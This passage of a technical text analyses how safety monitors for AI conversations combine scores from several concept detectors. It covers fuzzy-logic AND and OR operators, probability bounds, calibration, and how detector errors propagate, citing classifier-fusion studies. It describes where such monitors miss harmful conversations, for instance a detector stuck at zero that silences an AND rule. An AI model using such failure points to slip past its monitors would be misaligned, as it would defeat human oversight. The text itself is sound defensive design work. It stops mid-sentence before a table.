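The range of possible probabilities is wider when a rule combines more concepts. An AND of five concepts that each have a probability of 0.9 can have any probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and an OR of twenty concepts at 0.05 each can have any from 0.05 to 1. The three standard operators gave very different results for these scores, but each result is the true probability under some pattern of overlap between the concepts.

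If the parcel message's scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 are probabilities, the probability that it satisfies the phishing rule is between 0.50 and 0.90. Using the maximum for OR and the Łukasiewicz AND gives the lower limit, and using the Łukasiewicz OR and the minimum for AND gives the upper one. The alarm threshold of 0.7 is inside this range, so even perfect probabilities for the three concepts would not determine whether the alarm should go off. A monitor could compute both limits and send a conversation to human review when the threshold falls between them. Dubois and Prade favour intervals for a similar reason. A single probability of 0.5 describes both a coin that landed heads in half of a million throws and a coin nobody has thrown, whereas an interval can show the difference.

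The bounds also rule out some formulas for AND. If two concepts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability that both are present is at most 0.6, but the geometric mean of the two scores is 0.735. Any mean that exceeds the lower score has this problem and needs correction before it can be read as the probability of the AND.

### Why detectors are rarely independent

The product is correct if, once the scores are known, finding out that one concept is present would not change the probability of the other. Whether this holds depends on where the doubt comes from. Consider three messages on which both detectors give 0.5:

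- "Pay me by Friday or else, haha" is either a joke or serious. If it is serious, it contains both a threat and a payment demand, and if it is a joke, it contains neither. The AND has a probability of 0.5, which the minimum gives.
- "We'll take care of your brother" is either a threat or an offer of help. For the rule "makes a threat AND offers help", the probability is 0, which Łukasiewicz gives.
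- A long email has an ambiguous phrase in its first line and an unclear request in its last, and neither helps to interpret the other. The probability is 0.25, which the product gives.

Probes that read the same activations tend to make the same errors. If the activations represent a sarcastic message as sincere, every probe on that layer receives the same misleading input. Sharing even one input can make two probes' outputs correlated. If one probe adds activations 1 and 2, another adds activations 1 and 3, and the three activations are independent with equal variance, the outputs have a correlation of 0.5. Real probes usually share every activation in a layer, and those activations are themselves correlated, so the probes' outputs would be uncorrelated only if these effects happened to cancel. Training two probes on the same texts is another source of correlation, because both can learn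 the same accidental features of those texts.

When two detectors are unsure for a common reason, multiplying their scores gives the wrong probability that both concepts are present. Correlated scores alone do not cause this error. Perfect detectors would give only 0 or 1, and the product would be correct however often the concepts occurred together.

Builders usually join concepts with AND because the concepts occur together in some kind of harm. The true probability that all the concepts are present is therefore probably between the product and the minimum of their individual probabilities in most cases. This is an inference from how people write rules, and it fails for concepts that exclude each other. It suggests that the Łukasiewicz AND is more useful as a guaranteed lower bound than as an estimate.

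### Calibrated detectors in a miscalibrated rule

A rule's combined score can be poorly calibrated even when every detector in the rule is perfectly calibrated. In the invented example below, a monitor applies the rule "makes a threat AND asks for payment" to two groups of 100 conversations. Within each group, every conversation gets the same pair of scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
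| Threat score | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Payment score | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Conversations with both concepts | 50 | 42 |
| With a threat only | 10 | 48 |
| With a payment request only | 10 | 8 |
| With neither | 30 | 2 |
| **True share with both** | **0.50** | **0.42** |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both detectors are calibrated. Of the 100 conversations with a threat score of 0.6, 60 contain a threat, and of the 100 with a score of 0.9, 90 do. The payment scores of 0.6 and 0.5 also match their shares. But no operator gives the true share of conversations that contain both concepts in either group. The minimum is too high in both groups and Łukasiewicz is too low, as expected from the bounds. The product is too low in group 1, where the concepts mostly occur together, and slightly too high in group 2, where they occur together slightly less often than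 they would by chance.

Changing the rule to an OR doesn't help, because none of the three operators gives the true shares of 0.70 and 0.98. The maximum gives 0.60 and 0.90, the product gives 0.84 and 0.95, and the Łukasiewicz operator gives 1 for both.

The operators also rank the groups differently by how suspicious they are. Group 1 contains more conversations with both concepts, but only the minimum ranks it higher. This result is specific to the example and doesn't show that the minimum is better in general. If only 36 conversations in group 1 contained both concepts, as independence would imply, only the other two operators would rank the groups correctly.

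Real detectors are calibrated over all traffic, not separately for each score of the other detector, so the probability of the AND can exceed the minimum of the two scores. Suppose 60% of all conversations with a threat score of 0.6 contain a threat, but 80% of those that also have a payment score of 0.7 do. If the payment score is accurate within this subgroup, the AND could have a probability of up to 0.7 there, even though the lower score is 0.6. The Fréchet bounds still hold, but only for probabilities measured within the subgroup.

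### What recalibration repairs

Builders can correct the final score in the same way as a single detector's score. They collect conversations that people have labelled by whether they satisfy the rule, then fit a curve that maps final scores to how often the rule was satisfied. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with adjustable steepness and position. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the data. This function can take many more shapes than the Platt curve, but it needs more labelled cases and gives all scores on one step the same value. The mean of several calibrated detectors of the same concept can also need such a correction.

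For the minimum in the example, either method can map 0.50 to 0.42 and 0.60 to 0.50, so the final scores are exactly right. The product is harder to correct because its lower score, 0.36, belongs to the group with the higher share, so an accurate curve would have to fall as the score rises. Isotonic regression can't fit a falling curve, so it merges the groups and gives both the average share, 0.46. The result is calibrated, since 92 of the 200 conversations contain both concepts, but the monitor can no longer distinguish the groups.

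Recalibrating the combined score with an increasing curve never reverses the order of two cases, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking. Correcting the individual detectors before combining their scores can change the ranking, but it provides no information about how the concepts overlap. If the ranking remains wrong, the builder needs a different operator or more information.

The curve is valid only for the rule that produced the scores. If a builder adds "sets a deadline" to the AND, the final score refers to a different event, and the old frequencies no longer apply. Switching from the minimum to the product leaves the event unchanged but changes the scores, so the curve's input for group 1 would be 0.36 instead of 0.60.

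Changes in traffic also make the curve outdated. Suppose conversations with both concepts become ten times rarer in group 1 and everything else stays the same. Their share falls from 50 in 100 to 5 in 55, or 9%, but the recalibrated minimum still gives 0.50. Traffic can also change only in how often the concepts overlap. Suppose instead that group 1 comes to contain 30 conversations with both concepts, 30 with only a threat, 30 with only a payment request and 10 with neither. Each detector's score of 0.6 is still right, but the true share for the AND is now 0.30 and the monitor still gives 0.50. Checks on the individual detectors would not reveal this error, so the builder has to keep labelling conversations by whether they satisfy the whole rule.

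Sharing one threshold between rules of different lengths is unsafe without recalibration, because the same combined score can correspond to very different probabilities. If scores are multiplied and the threshold is 0.7, two concepts at 0.85 score 0.72 and raise an alarm, while five at 0.9 score 0.59 and do not. If the two concepts are independent, 0.72 is the correct probability that both are present. If the five nearly always occur together, the true probability that all five are present can be 0.85, and the monitor misses the more dangerous conversation.

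The minimum can overstate the probability that all the concepts in a rule are present. Five independent concepts, each with a probability of 0.8, have a joint probability of 0.33, but their minimum is 0.8, so the alarm goes off. The geometric mean adjusts for the number of concepts, but it is not a probability either, because the same mean corresponds to a lower joint probability when the rule joins more independent concepts.

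If every rule has its own calibration curve, a threshold of 0.7 means the same probability for every rule. Fitting these curves requires labelled conversations for each rule, including the rules for rare harms, where examples are hardest to find. A curve fitted on short conversations may also be inaccurate for long ones, which have more chances for a false alarm.

### The pet fish objection

So far, we have treated the harm as exactly the AND of the rule's concepts. Psychologists have found that people often do not combine concepts this way. In 1981, Osherson and Smith raised this objection to fuzzy sets with the example of a pet fish. A guppy is a very typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. No t-norm can reproduce this judgment, because a t-norm's output never exceeds the lower of the scores it combines.

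Smith and Osherson (1982), in *Conceptual Combination And Fuzzy Set Theory*, tested the idea with 48 pictures and three groups of 20 people. One group rated how well each picture fitted an adjective such as "brown", another rated the fit to a noun such as "apple", and the third rated the fit to the combination. Pictures such as a brown apple, where the adjective counts against the noun, scored on average 6.93 for the adjective, 3.54 for the noun and 8.52 for the combination on a ten-point scale. The combination's score was far above the minimum of the other two and even above their maximum. The minimum also failed when the adjective was neutral, as in "unsliced apple", where Smith and Osherson had expected it to work. Those pictures scored 8.71 for the adjective, 7.25 for the noun and 8.65 for the combination. The product and the average did not fit the ratings either.

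Zadeh replied in 1982 that typicality differs from membership. A guppy is an atypical fish, but it is fully a fish and, if someone keeps it at home, fully a pet. Its degree of membership is then 1 for both concepts, so the minimum is also 1 and the contradiction disappears. However, Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that many of the problems Osherson and Smith found come from fuzzy set theory itself.

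Hampton's *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* reviews later experiments that Zadeh's distinction does not explain, because they also asked whether things belong to a category. In one series, people rated whether activities such as chess and archery were sports, whether they were games, and whether they were "sports that are games", on a scale from −3 to +3 where a positive number meant yes. A formula based on the two separate ratings predicted the combined rating with an average correlation of about 0.97. The formula resembled a geometric mean more than any t-norm. Activities on the borderline of both categories were also on the borderline of the combination, whereas the product would turn two scores of 0.5 into 0.25. A strong rating for one category could also make up for a weak rating for the other.

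Some of Hampton's results violate the Fréchet bounds, so no pattern of overlap between the concepts can explain them.

| Item and composite category | Share who accepted each component | Share who accepted the composite | Fréchet limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree house: "a dwelling that is not a building" | 74% and 20% | 100% | At most 20% |
| Refrigerator: "house furnishings or furniture" | 90% and 70% | 58% | At least 90% |
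| Mushroom: "fruits or vegetables" | 0% and 50% | 90% | At most 50% |

Different people answered each question, which could explain small discrepancies but hardly gaps of 30 to 80 percentage points. People also accepted too few items for "house furnishings or furniture" and too many for "fruits or vegetables", so no single formula for OR fits both. Hampton concludes that the formula depends on what the concepts mean. When people combine "pet" and "fish", they drop features that conflict, such as being cuddly and living in the ocean, and add new ones, such as living in a tank. A guppy fits the combined concept better than it fits either "pet" or "fish".

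Another possible explanation is that people reason badly about combinations. Hampton compares the results with an experiment in which people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and there is no reason to design a monitor that makes the same mistake.

How much the objection matters for a monitor depends on whether its rule defines the harm or approximates it. If a policy forbids messages that contain both a threat and a payment request, the harm is an AND by definition, and the Fréchet bounds apply. If the rule approximates a concept that reviewers judge as a whole, such as extortion, the bounds may not apply. The message "It would be a shame if those photos got out. Donations are always welcome." is a weak example of both a threat and a payment request, but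 a clear example of extortion. If both detectors give 0.5, neither a t-norm nor a mean can exceed 0.5. Recalibration could raise the result, but it would do the same for every other message with the same combined score.

### Adding a score for the joint concept

One way out is to score the combination directly and use that score along with the separate ones. Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, do this for searches such as "A and B" or "A but not B". Their scores come from an encoder, a neural network that converts texts or images into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two items are. For an AND, NSFL uses the similarity of an item to A, to B and to the full query that names both. If these scores are a, b and j, the result is

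2j − max(a, b),

except that when j is greater than a + b, NSFL returns j unchanged. The formula starts with the joint score and adds the difference between it and the higher separate score. An item therefore gains if the joint phrase fits it better than either concept alone, and loses if it doesn't.

In one example, an image scores 0.35 for "dog", 0.30 for "man" and 0.20 for "giraffe". It scores 0.44 for the phrase "dog and man" and 0.27 for "dog and giraffe". The formula raises the "dog and man" score to 0.53 and lowers the "dog and giraffe" score to 0.19, which doubles the gap between them. Taking the minimum of the two single-word scores would have given 0.30 and 0.20.

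The joint score needs an adjustment for NOT. The same image scores 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe", almost the same as for "dog and giraffe", because the word "not" has little effect on an encoder's output. For "A but not B", NSFL scores the phrase without "not", measures how much adding B changed the score for A, and subtracts a share of that change.

Vexler and colleagues tested NSFL on 1,727 queries over 325,000 Wikipedia documents. An ordinary search with the full query first picked 1,000 candidates, and each method then reordered them. The table gives mean average precision for three encoders. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank closer to the top. Each figure is an average over six kinds of query, including AND, OR and NOT.

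| Method | BGE-Large | E5-base-v2 | LogiCoL-E5-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full query only | 0.0648 | 0.0690 | 0.1185 |
| Minimum and maximum | 0.0555 | 0.0594 | 0.0977 |
| Product | 0.0535 | 0.0543 | 0.1059 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.0626 | 0.0608 | 0.1107 |
| NSFL | 0.0793 | 0.0836 | 0.1414 |

This experiment changes the operator while keeping the scores fixed, a comparison that is missing for rule-based monitors. All three standard pairs of operators did worse than the full query alone, so splitting a query into concepts and recombining the scores lost more information than it added. Putting each concept's scores on a common scale before taking the minimum or maximum helped little or not at all. Łukasiewicz did best of the three pairs with every encoder, even though its AND gave 22% to 41% of the candidates a score of 0. That ranking may not carry over to monitors, because similarity scores are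 not probabilities and rarely come close to 1, where the Łukasiewicz AND works best.

NSFL's advantage was largest for queries with NOT, where it gained up to 81% over the full query. For a plain AND of two concepts, it gained 37% with BGE-Large but only 3% with LogiCoL-E5-v2, an encoder already trained on logical queries. With SigLIP, an encoder for images and text, it lost 7%.

A safety monitor using the method would need to recalibrate the output, since 2j − max(a, b) can be negative or greater than 1. Vexler and colleagues also define a separate formula for each kind of query, and these formulas cannot be nested inside one another, so a rule such as the phishing rule would need its own formula. Obtaining the joint score is a larger problem. A prompted language model can score "this message demands money under threat" as easily as either concept alone, but a probe needs labelled examples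 of the combination, which builders hope to avoid needing by writing rules over simple concepts.

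## How an error in one detector passes through the rule

Detectors make mistakes even when nobody tries to fool them. A probe may score a joke as sincere, or give a low score to a clear threat written in slang because its training texts contained little slang. The rule then combines the wrong score with the others, and the operator determines how much of the error reaches the final score.

### How far the result moves

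An operator's slope, or partial derivative, for one score is how much the result changes per unit change in that score while the others stay the same. With a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the score changes the result by about 0.05. If the operator has a Lipschitz constant K and no score is off by more than δ, the result is guaranteed to be off by at most Kδ.

The table gives both for n scores. The last two columns show how many faulty detectors it takes to force the result to 0 or to 1, whatever the other scores are.

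| Operator | Slope for one score | Lipschitz constant | Faulty detectors that can force a 0 | Faulty detectors that can force a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest score, 0 for the others | 1 | 1 | n |
| Maximum | 1 for the highest score, 0 for the others | 1 | n | 1 |
| Product AND | Product of the other scores | n | 1 | n |
| Łukasiewicz AND | 1 if the result is above 0, otherwise 0 | n | 1 | n |
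| Arithmetic mean | 1/n | 1 | n | n |
| Geometric mean | Result divided by n times the score | None | 1 | n |
| Median, for odd n | 1 for the middle score, 0 for the others | 1 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

If five detectors can each be off by 0.05, the minimum is off by at most 0.05. When all five scores are close to 1 and wrong in the same direction, the product can be off by 0.23 and the Łukasiewicz AND by 0.25. The geometric mean has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit as a score approaches 0. For example, if four scores are 1 and the fifth rises from 0 to 0.05, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.55.

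Now suppose a conversation contains all three concepts in an AND rule, and each detector gives 0.9. Then suppose one detector misses its concept and gives 0.3 instead.

| Operator | All scores at 0.9 | One score at 0.3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
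| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The minimum and the Łukasiewicz AND change by the full amount of the error. The product falls in the same proportion as the wrong score, here to a third of its old value. False detections affect an OR in the same way that misses affect an AND. If three absent concepts score 0.1 and one score wrongly rises to 0.7, the maximum rises from 0.10 to 0.70, the product OR from 0.27 to 0.76 and the Łukasiewicz OR from 0.30 to 0.90.

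An AND suppresses many false detections because another required concept will often score low. If that other score is 0.1, an error of 0.5 changes the product of the two by only 0.05. An OR suppresses many misses because another concept may already score high. A permanently broken detector does the most damage when it causes misses in an AND or false detections in an OR. If it is stuck at 0, no t-norm AND that includes it can raise an alarm, and if it is stuck at 1, every t-conorm OR that includes it scores 1 for every conversation.

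The phishing rule contains both AND and OR. For the parcel message's scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the slopes with minimum and maximum are 0, 1 and 0, so a small error changes the result only if it is in the "click" detector. With the product, the slopes are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.36, and with Łukasiewicz all three are 1. If the "click" detector missed the link and gave 0, the result would fall from 0.60 to 0.30 with minimum and maximum, from 0.65 to 0.27 with the product and from 0.80 to 0.20 with Łukasiewicz.

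### What tolerance costs

A single low score has little influence on the arithmetic mean and can have none on the median. This limits the effect of a missed concept, but it also limits the effect of a low score that is correct. If a rule requires all three phishing concepts and a genuine delivery notice scores 0.9 on two of them and 0.05 on the third, a request for personal information, the arithmetic mean is 0.62 and the median is 0.90. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether the third detector missed a request or there was none.

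In an invented example, three detectors make independent errors, and each one's score exceeds the threshold in 90% of the conversations that contain its concept and in 5% of those that do not. The minimum exceeds the threshold only if all three scores do, while the median exceeds it if at least two do.

| Operator | Alarms when all three concepts are present | Alarms when one is absent |
|---|---|---|
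| Minimum | 73% | 4% |
| Median | 97% | 82% |

The median catches most of the harmful conversations that the minimum misses, but it also raises an alarm on four out of five near misses, the harmless conversations that contain two of the concepts. Ordinary commercial email very often contains two of the phishing concepts, so the median would probably raise too many false alarms there.

The minimum misses more harmful conversations as the rule includes more concepts. With five such detectors, it catches 59% of them. A rule that accepts any four of the five concepts catches 92%, but raises the same kind of false alarm. Improving the detectors avoids this trade-off. If each detects its concept 98% of the time, the minimum of five catches 90% of harmful conversations.

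### Worst-case and average errors

Nguyen, Kreinovich and Tolbert showed in *On robustness of fuzzy logics* (1993) that minimum and maximum are the most robust operations for AND and OR, meaning that they give the best guarantee against error. According to Hernandez and Nava in *Least Sensitive (Most Robust) Fuzzy “Exclusive Or” Operations*, no other t-norm or t-conorm is as robust.

The minimum is the only t-norm with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose a t-norm has this constant, and both of its scores fall from 1 to a. Each score changes by 1 − a, so the result, which starts at 1, cannot fall below a. It cannot exceed a either, because a t-norm never exceeds its lower score. The AND of a with itself is therefore a, and the minimum is the only t-norm for which this is true for every a. The arithmetic mean and the median also have a constant of 1, but they are not t-norms.

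Cohen, Bokati and colleagues, in *Why Fuzzy Techniques in Explainable AI*, consider the average case as well. They assume small, independent errors of equal variance in two scores a and b. The variance of the result f is then proportional to

(∂f/∂a)² + (∂f/∂b)²,

which they average over all pairs of scores from 0 to 1. The product has the lowest average of any t-norm, at 2/3, while the minimum and Łukasiewicz both have 1. The arithmetic mean would have 1/2. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend minimum and maximum for controlling a single drone, where one large deviation could be disastrous, and the product operators for a swarm, where some drones may fail.

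For a monitor, the average favours the product too much, because it counts all pairs of scores equally and the product is least sensitive to detector errors where both scores are low. For scores of 0.2 and 0.1, which are far too low to raise an alarm, the expression is 0.05 for the product and 1 for the minimum. For scores of 0.9 and 0.8, which are typical of the harmful conversations the rule should catch, it is 1.45 for the product and still 1 for the minimum.

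In a simulation by Marin Ortega, Espín Andrade and Marx Gómez, geometric and arithmetic means were more robust than the minimum, maximum and product operators. The geometric mean's robustness probably depends on how often scores come close to 0, where small errors have large effects.

### Why the minimum comes out low and the maximum high

Errors that average to zero in each detector need not average to zero in the result. Suppose two concepts should both score 0.8, and each detector adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Call the noisy scores X and Y. Their minimum is

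min(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 − |X − Y|/2.

The minimum of two scores, X and Y, equals their mean minus |X − Y|/2. If both true scores are the same, the mean is correct on average, and the subtraction can only lower the result. For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, |X − Y| averages 2σ/√π, so the minimum is too low by an average of σ/√π, or 0.56 standard deviations. The maximum is too high by the same amount. If both true scores are 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the minimum averages 0.744 and the maximum 0.856.

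The bias grows with the number of detectors, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. If twenty concepts should all score 0.2 and σ is again 0.1, an OR that takes the maximum would average 0.39. Even if the errors are not normally distributed, as long as they average to zero, the minimum will on average be correct or too low and the maximum correct or too high.

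A lower threshold cannot fully correct for this, because the size of the bias varies between conversations. If the correct scores are 0.9 and 0.5, the second detector almost always gives the lower score, and the bias practically disappears. The bias is largest when several scores are nearly equal, as they are when every required concept is clearly present. The arithmetic mean does not have this bias, and the product does not have it either if the errors are independent. If the errors tend to have the same sign, the product is too high on average.

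The minimum also reduces random variation. Tumer and Ghosh, in *Robust Combining of Disparate Classifiers through Order Statistics*, give the size of the reduction for normally distributed errors. The minimum or maximum of two equally good scores has 68% of the variance of a single score. With three scores, the minimum or maximum has 56%, the median 45% and the arithmetic mean 33%.

In the systems that Tumer and Ghosh studied, the bias did no harm. Their classifiers chose between classes, and taking the maximum for each class raised every class's score by the same expected amount, so the bias favored no class. A safety monitor instead compares one score with a fixed threshold, so the shift does not cancel out.

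### The product and sum rules of 1998

The best-known comparison of combination formulas is a pattern recognition paper, *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998). It considers R classifiers that each measure something different about an object and estimate the probability that the object belongs to a given class, such as the digit 7. The paper compares ways to combine their estimates P₁, P₂, …, P_R into one.

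Their first assumption is that the measurements are independent within each class. Bayes' theorem then makes the combined probability of a class proportional to

P^(1−R) × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_R,

where P is the prior, the share of objects that belong to the class. If all classes are equally common, the prior makes no difference to the ranking, and the system picks the class with the highest product.

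The sum rule needs a second assumption, that no measurement says much, so that every estimate is close to the prior. Each P_i can then be written as P(1 + d_i) with a small d_i. Multiplying out the product and dropping every term that contains two or more of the d's leaves

(1 − R)P + P₁ + P₂ + … + P_R.

When the classes are equally common, this means picking the class with the highest average. Kittler and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic in most applications, but the sum rule did better than the product rule in both of their experiments.

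Their explanation is that the sum is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If classifier i is off by e_i, the error multiplies the product by approximately

1 + e₁/P₁ + e₂/P₂ + … + e_R/P_R

and the sum of the estimates by

1 + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_R) / (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_R).

In the product, each error is divided by its own probability, so the same error has a larger effect when the probability is small. Suppose three classifiers should give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and each gives 0.01 too little. The product loses 12% of its value and the sum loses 1.6%. Most of the product's loss comes from the third classifier, because its error is a tenth of its score. The formula for the product assumes that each error is much smaller than the probability it affects, and it fails when a probability is 0. Kittler and colleagues say this sensitivity to error is a plausible explanation of their results, or at least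 a contributing factor.

The first experiment tested identity checks based on a frontal photograph, a profile photograph and a voice recording, with a database of 37 people. The second used four classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from American envelopes, with 2,213 test images. For the first experiment, the table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts equal shares of people.

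| Method | Identity: equal error rate | Digits: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1.4% | 94.77% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.05% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.19% |
| Majority vote | not tested | 97.96% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.69% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.00% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.93% |

Kittler and colleagues conclude that the sum rule beats the others, but the median classified about three more digit images correctly. The identity results also don't clearly separate the sum from the product, because with one genuine claim per person, a single wrong rejection changes the rejection rate by 2.7 percentage points, more than the difference between the two rules. There is stronger evidence that the maximum fails on identity and that the product and minimum fail on digits, because those gaps are large.

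In both experiments, the maximum did exactly as well as one of the individual classifiers. In one experiment this was the frontal photograph classifier, the worst of the three, and in the other it was a digit classifier that assumes normally distributed features. Overconfidence could explain this. Kittler and colleagues list 20 digits that another classifier got wrong, and the normal-distribution classifier gave the correct digit a score of 1.00 for 16 of them. A classifier that gives such extreme scores will usually determine the maximum, whether it is right or wrong.

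### Zero scores and the product

The product did badly in the digit experiment because some classifiers gave the correct digit a probability of 0. For one image of a 0, three classifiers gave the correct digit 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, and the fourth gave it 0.00. The average is 0.74, but the product and the minimum are both 0. The fourth classifier gave a score of 0.00 to 15 of the 20 digits in the list. Another classifier gave 0 to all ten digits whenever an image matched none of its stored shapes, so the product was 0 for every digit and could not be used to choose one.

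Researchers later tried to improve the product rule. *Improving the performance of the product fusion strategy* (Alkoot and Kittler, 2000) confirms that the sum outperforms the product, especially when the estimates are very noisy. *Improving Product by Moderating k-NN Classifiers* (2001) addresses the "veto effect" of zero estimates in classifiers that look at the most similar training examples. If none of the five nearest examples belongs to a class, the simple estimate is 0 out of 5. A Bayesian prior raises the estimate above 0, to 1 in 7 with two classes and a uniform prior.

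This repair works much better for choosing between classes than for a monitor's threshold. If scores could not fall below 0.01, the product for the image of a 0 would be 0.0094. The products for the other nine digits would be far smaller, so the system would choose correctly. A monitor that combined four concepts with the same scores would also get 0.0094, far below a threshold of 0.7. A product AND therefore needs a much lower threshold or detectors that rarely give a very low score to a concept that is present.

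### Later tests with different winners

van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers*, ran a similar test on 2,000 digits from the maps of a Dutch utility company and got a different ranking. With linear classifiers that assume normally distributed features, the product had an error rate of 1.9%, against 3.0% for the median and 3.1% for the mean. The best single classifier had 5.2%. The product probably benefited from classifiers that seldom gave the correct digit a score near 0.

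The test also shows how one bad detector affects each formula. Each of four classifiers compared digits with stored examples, using a different set of features. One classifier's features had incompatible scales, and it was wrong on 23.7% of the digits. Rescaling the features cut its error rate to 17.0% and left the other three classifiers unchanged.

| Combination | Error rate before rescaling | Error rate after rescaling |
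|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Majority vote | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Mean | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Minimum | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Product | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Median | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The bad classifier barely affected the median, as expected from its slopes. The mean's error rate more than doubled, even though each classifier had only a quarter of the weight. Before the rescaling, only the median did better than the best single classifier, which had an error rate of 2.8%.

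Alkoot and Kittler's *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors* found that adding a weaker classifier did not affect the sum but made voting worse, most visibly when the errors were uniformly distributed. So no formula tolerates every kind of bad detector, and it matters whether the detector is often slightly wrong or occasionally very wrong.

### From rival classes to joined concepts

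These experiments all combine classifiers that estimate the same thing. Multiplying scores gives a different result when the detectors look for different concepts. Suppose two phishing detectors give 0.9 and 0.3, and phishing and harmless messages are equally common. The product rule gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for phishing and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for harmless, so the probability of phishing is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the 0.9 is instead for "writes content" and the 0.3 is for "asks for personal information", and the two concepts are independent, the probability that both are present is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%.

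Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that the arithmetic and geometric means always give the same decision when there are two classes and two classifiers. If the classifiers give phishing probabilities of a and b, and the classes are equally common, the product rule chooses phishing when ab > (1 − a)(1 − b). The right-hand side expands to 1 − a − b + ab, so the condition reduces to a + b > 1, which is the same as an average above 0.5. The two formulas can disagree in an AND of two concepts. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have an average of 0.6 and a product of 0.27, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the average raises an alarm.

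The success of the sum rule is therefore weak evidence for averaging in an AND. Averaging helped with the digits because a lone low score for the correct digit was a mistake by definition, whereas a lone low score in an AND may correctly show that a required concept is absent. Builders can check how often such scores are wrong by collecting conversations from their own traffic in which exactly one required concept scores low, and labelling whether that concept is present. If it is usually present, the detector needs work, and a mean or a "four out of five" rule may help in the meantime.

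## Averaging several detectors of the same behaviour

Averaging is a poor substitute for AND, but it is a natural choice when several detectors are built to detect the same behaviour. The builder then wants the best single estimate from all their scores, and can use statistical theory to find it.

### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a particular set of scores occurs 11 times as often in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. That number is the likelihood ratio of the scores:

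P(these scores | harmful) / P(these scores | harmless).

A monitor should raise an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other use of the same scores catches more harmful conversations at the same false-positive rate.

Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, apply the lemma to detectors that output only yes or no. With n detectors, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of outputs. The builder counts how often each pattern occurs in harmful and harmless cases, sorts the patterns by likelihood ratio and raises an alarm for those above a cut-off. Barreno and colleagues prove that no Boolean rule over the same outputs has a better ROC curve. The best rule can be a surprising one, as in this example of theirs with two detectors, A and B:

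| Output | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Both no | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Only B yes | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Only A yes | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

Raising an alarm whenever detectors A and B give the same output catches 70% of harmful cases with 20% false positives. Detector A alone catches 60% with 40% false positives, and detector B alone catches 70% with 60% false positives. No average with positive weights can reproduce the matching rule, because such an average never falls when a detector switches from no to yes, while the matching rule turns the alarm off if one detector switches to yes and the other stays at no.

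Real detectors are unlikely to behave this oddly, and the method needs a lot of labelled data. Ten yes-or-no detectors can produce 1,024 patterns of outputs, many of which rarely occur, and the counting is even harder when detectors give scores with many possible values.

Independence offers a shortcut. If the detectors' errors are independent among harmful conversations and also among harmless ones, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios. Its logarithm is then a sum, which is easiest to calculate from log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of conversations that are harmful, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of the combined probability as

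L(p₁) + L(p₂) + … + L(pₙ) − (n − 1) L(b).

This is Kittler and colleagues' product rule on the log-odds scale. The last term is needed because every calibrated score includes the base rate, which should count only once. When half of all conversations are harmful, L(b) is 0 and the plain sum is correct.

Harm is usually rare. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful, and two independent detectors each give a conversation a 0.1 probability of harm. Each score has a likelihood ratio of 11, so together they multiply the odds of harm by 121, which raises the probability from 1% to 55%. Any average of the two scores would still be 0.1.

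The base rate shifts the summed log-odds equally for every conversation, so it doesn't change their ranking, and neither does dividing the sum by n, the number of detectors. A builder who sets the threshold on test data can therefore average the log-odds and get the best possible ROC curve, if the detectors are calibrated and their errors are independent.

### When AND or OR comes close

Barreno and colleagues prove that AND and OR are always among the optimal rules for combining yes-or-no detectors that are better than chance and have independent errors. A unanimous yes has the highest likelihood ratio and a unanimous no has the lowest, so AND is the strictest useful rule and OR is the most lenient.

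When detectors give graded scores, thresholding them first loses information. Suppose the log-odds from each of two detectors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless conversations, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart. With independent errors and thresholds that allow 1% false positives overall, the detection rates are:

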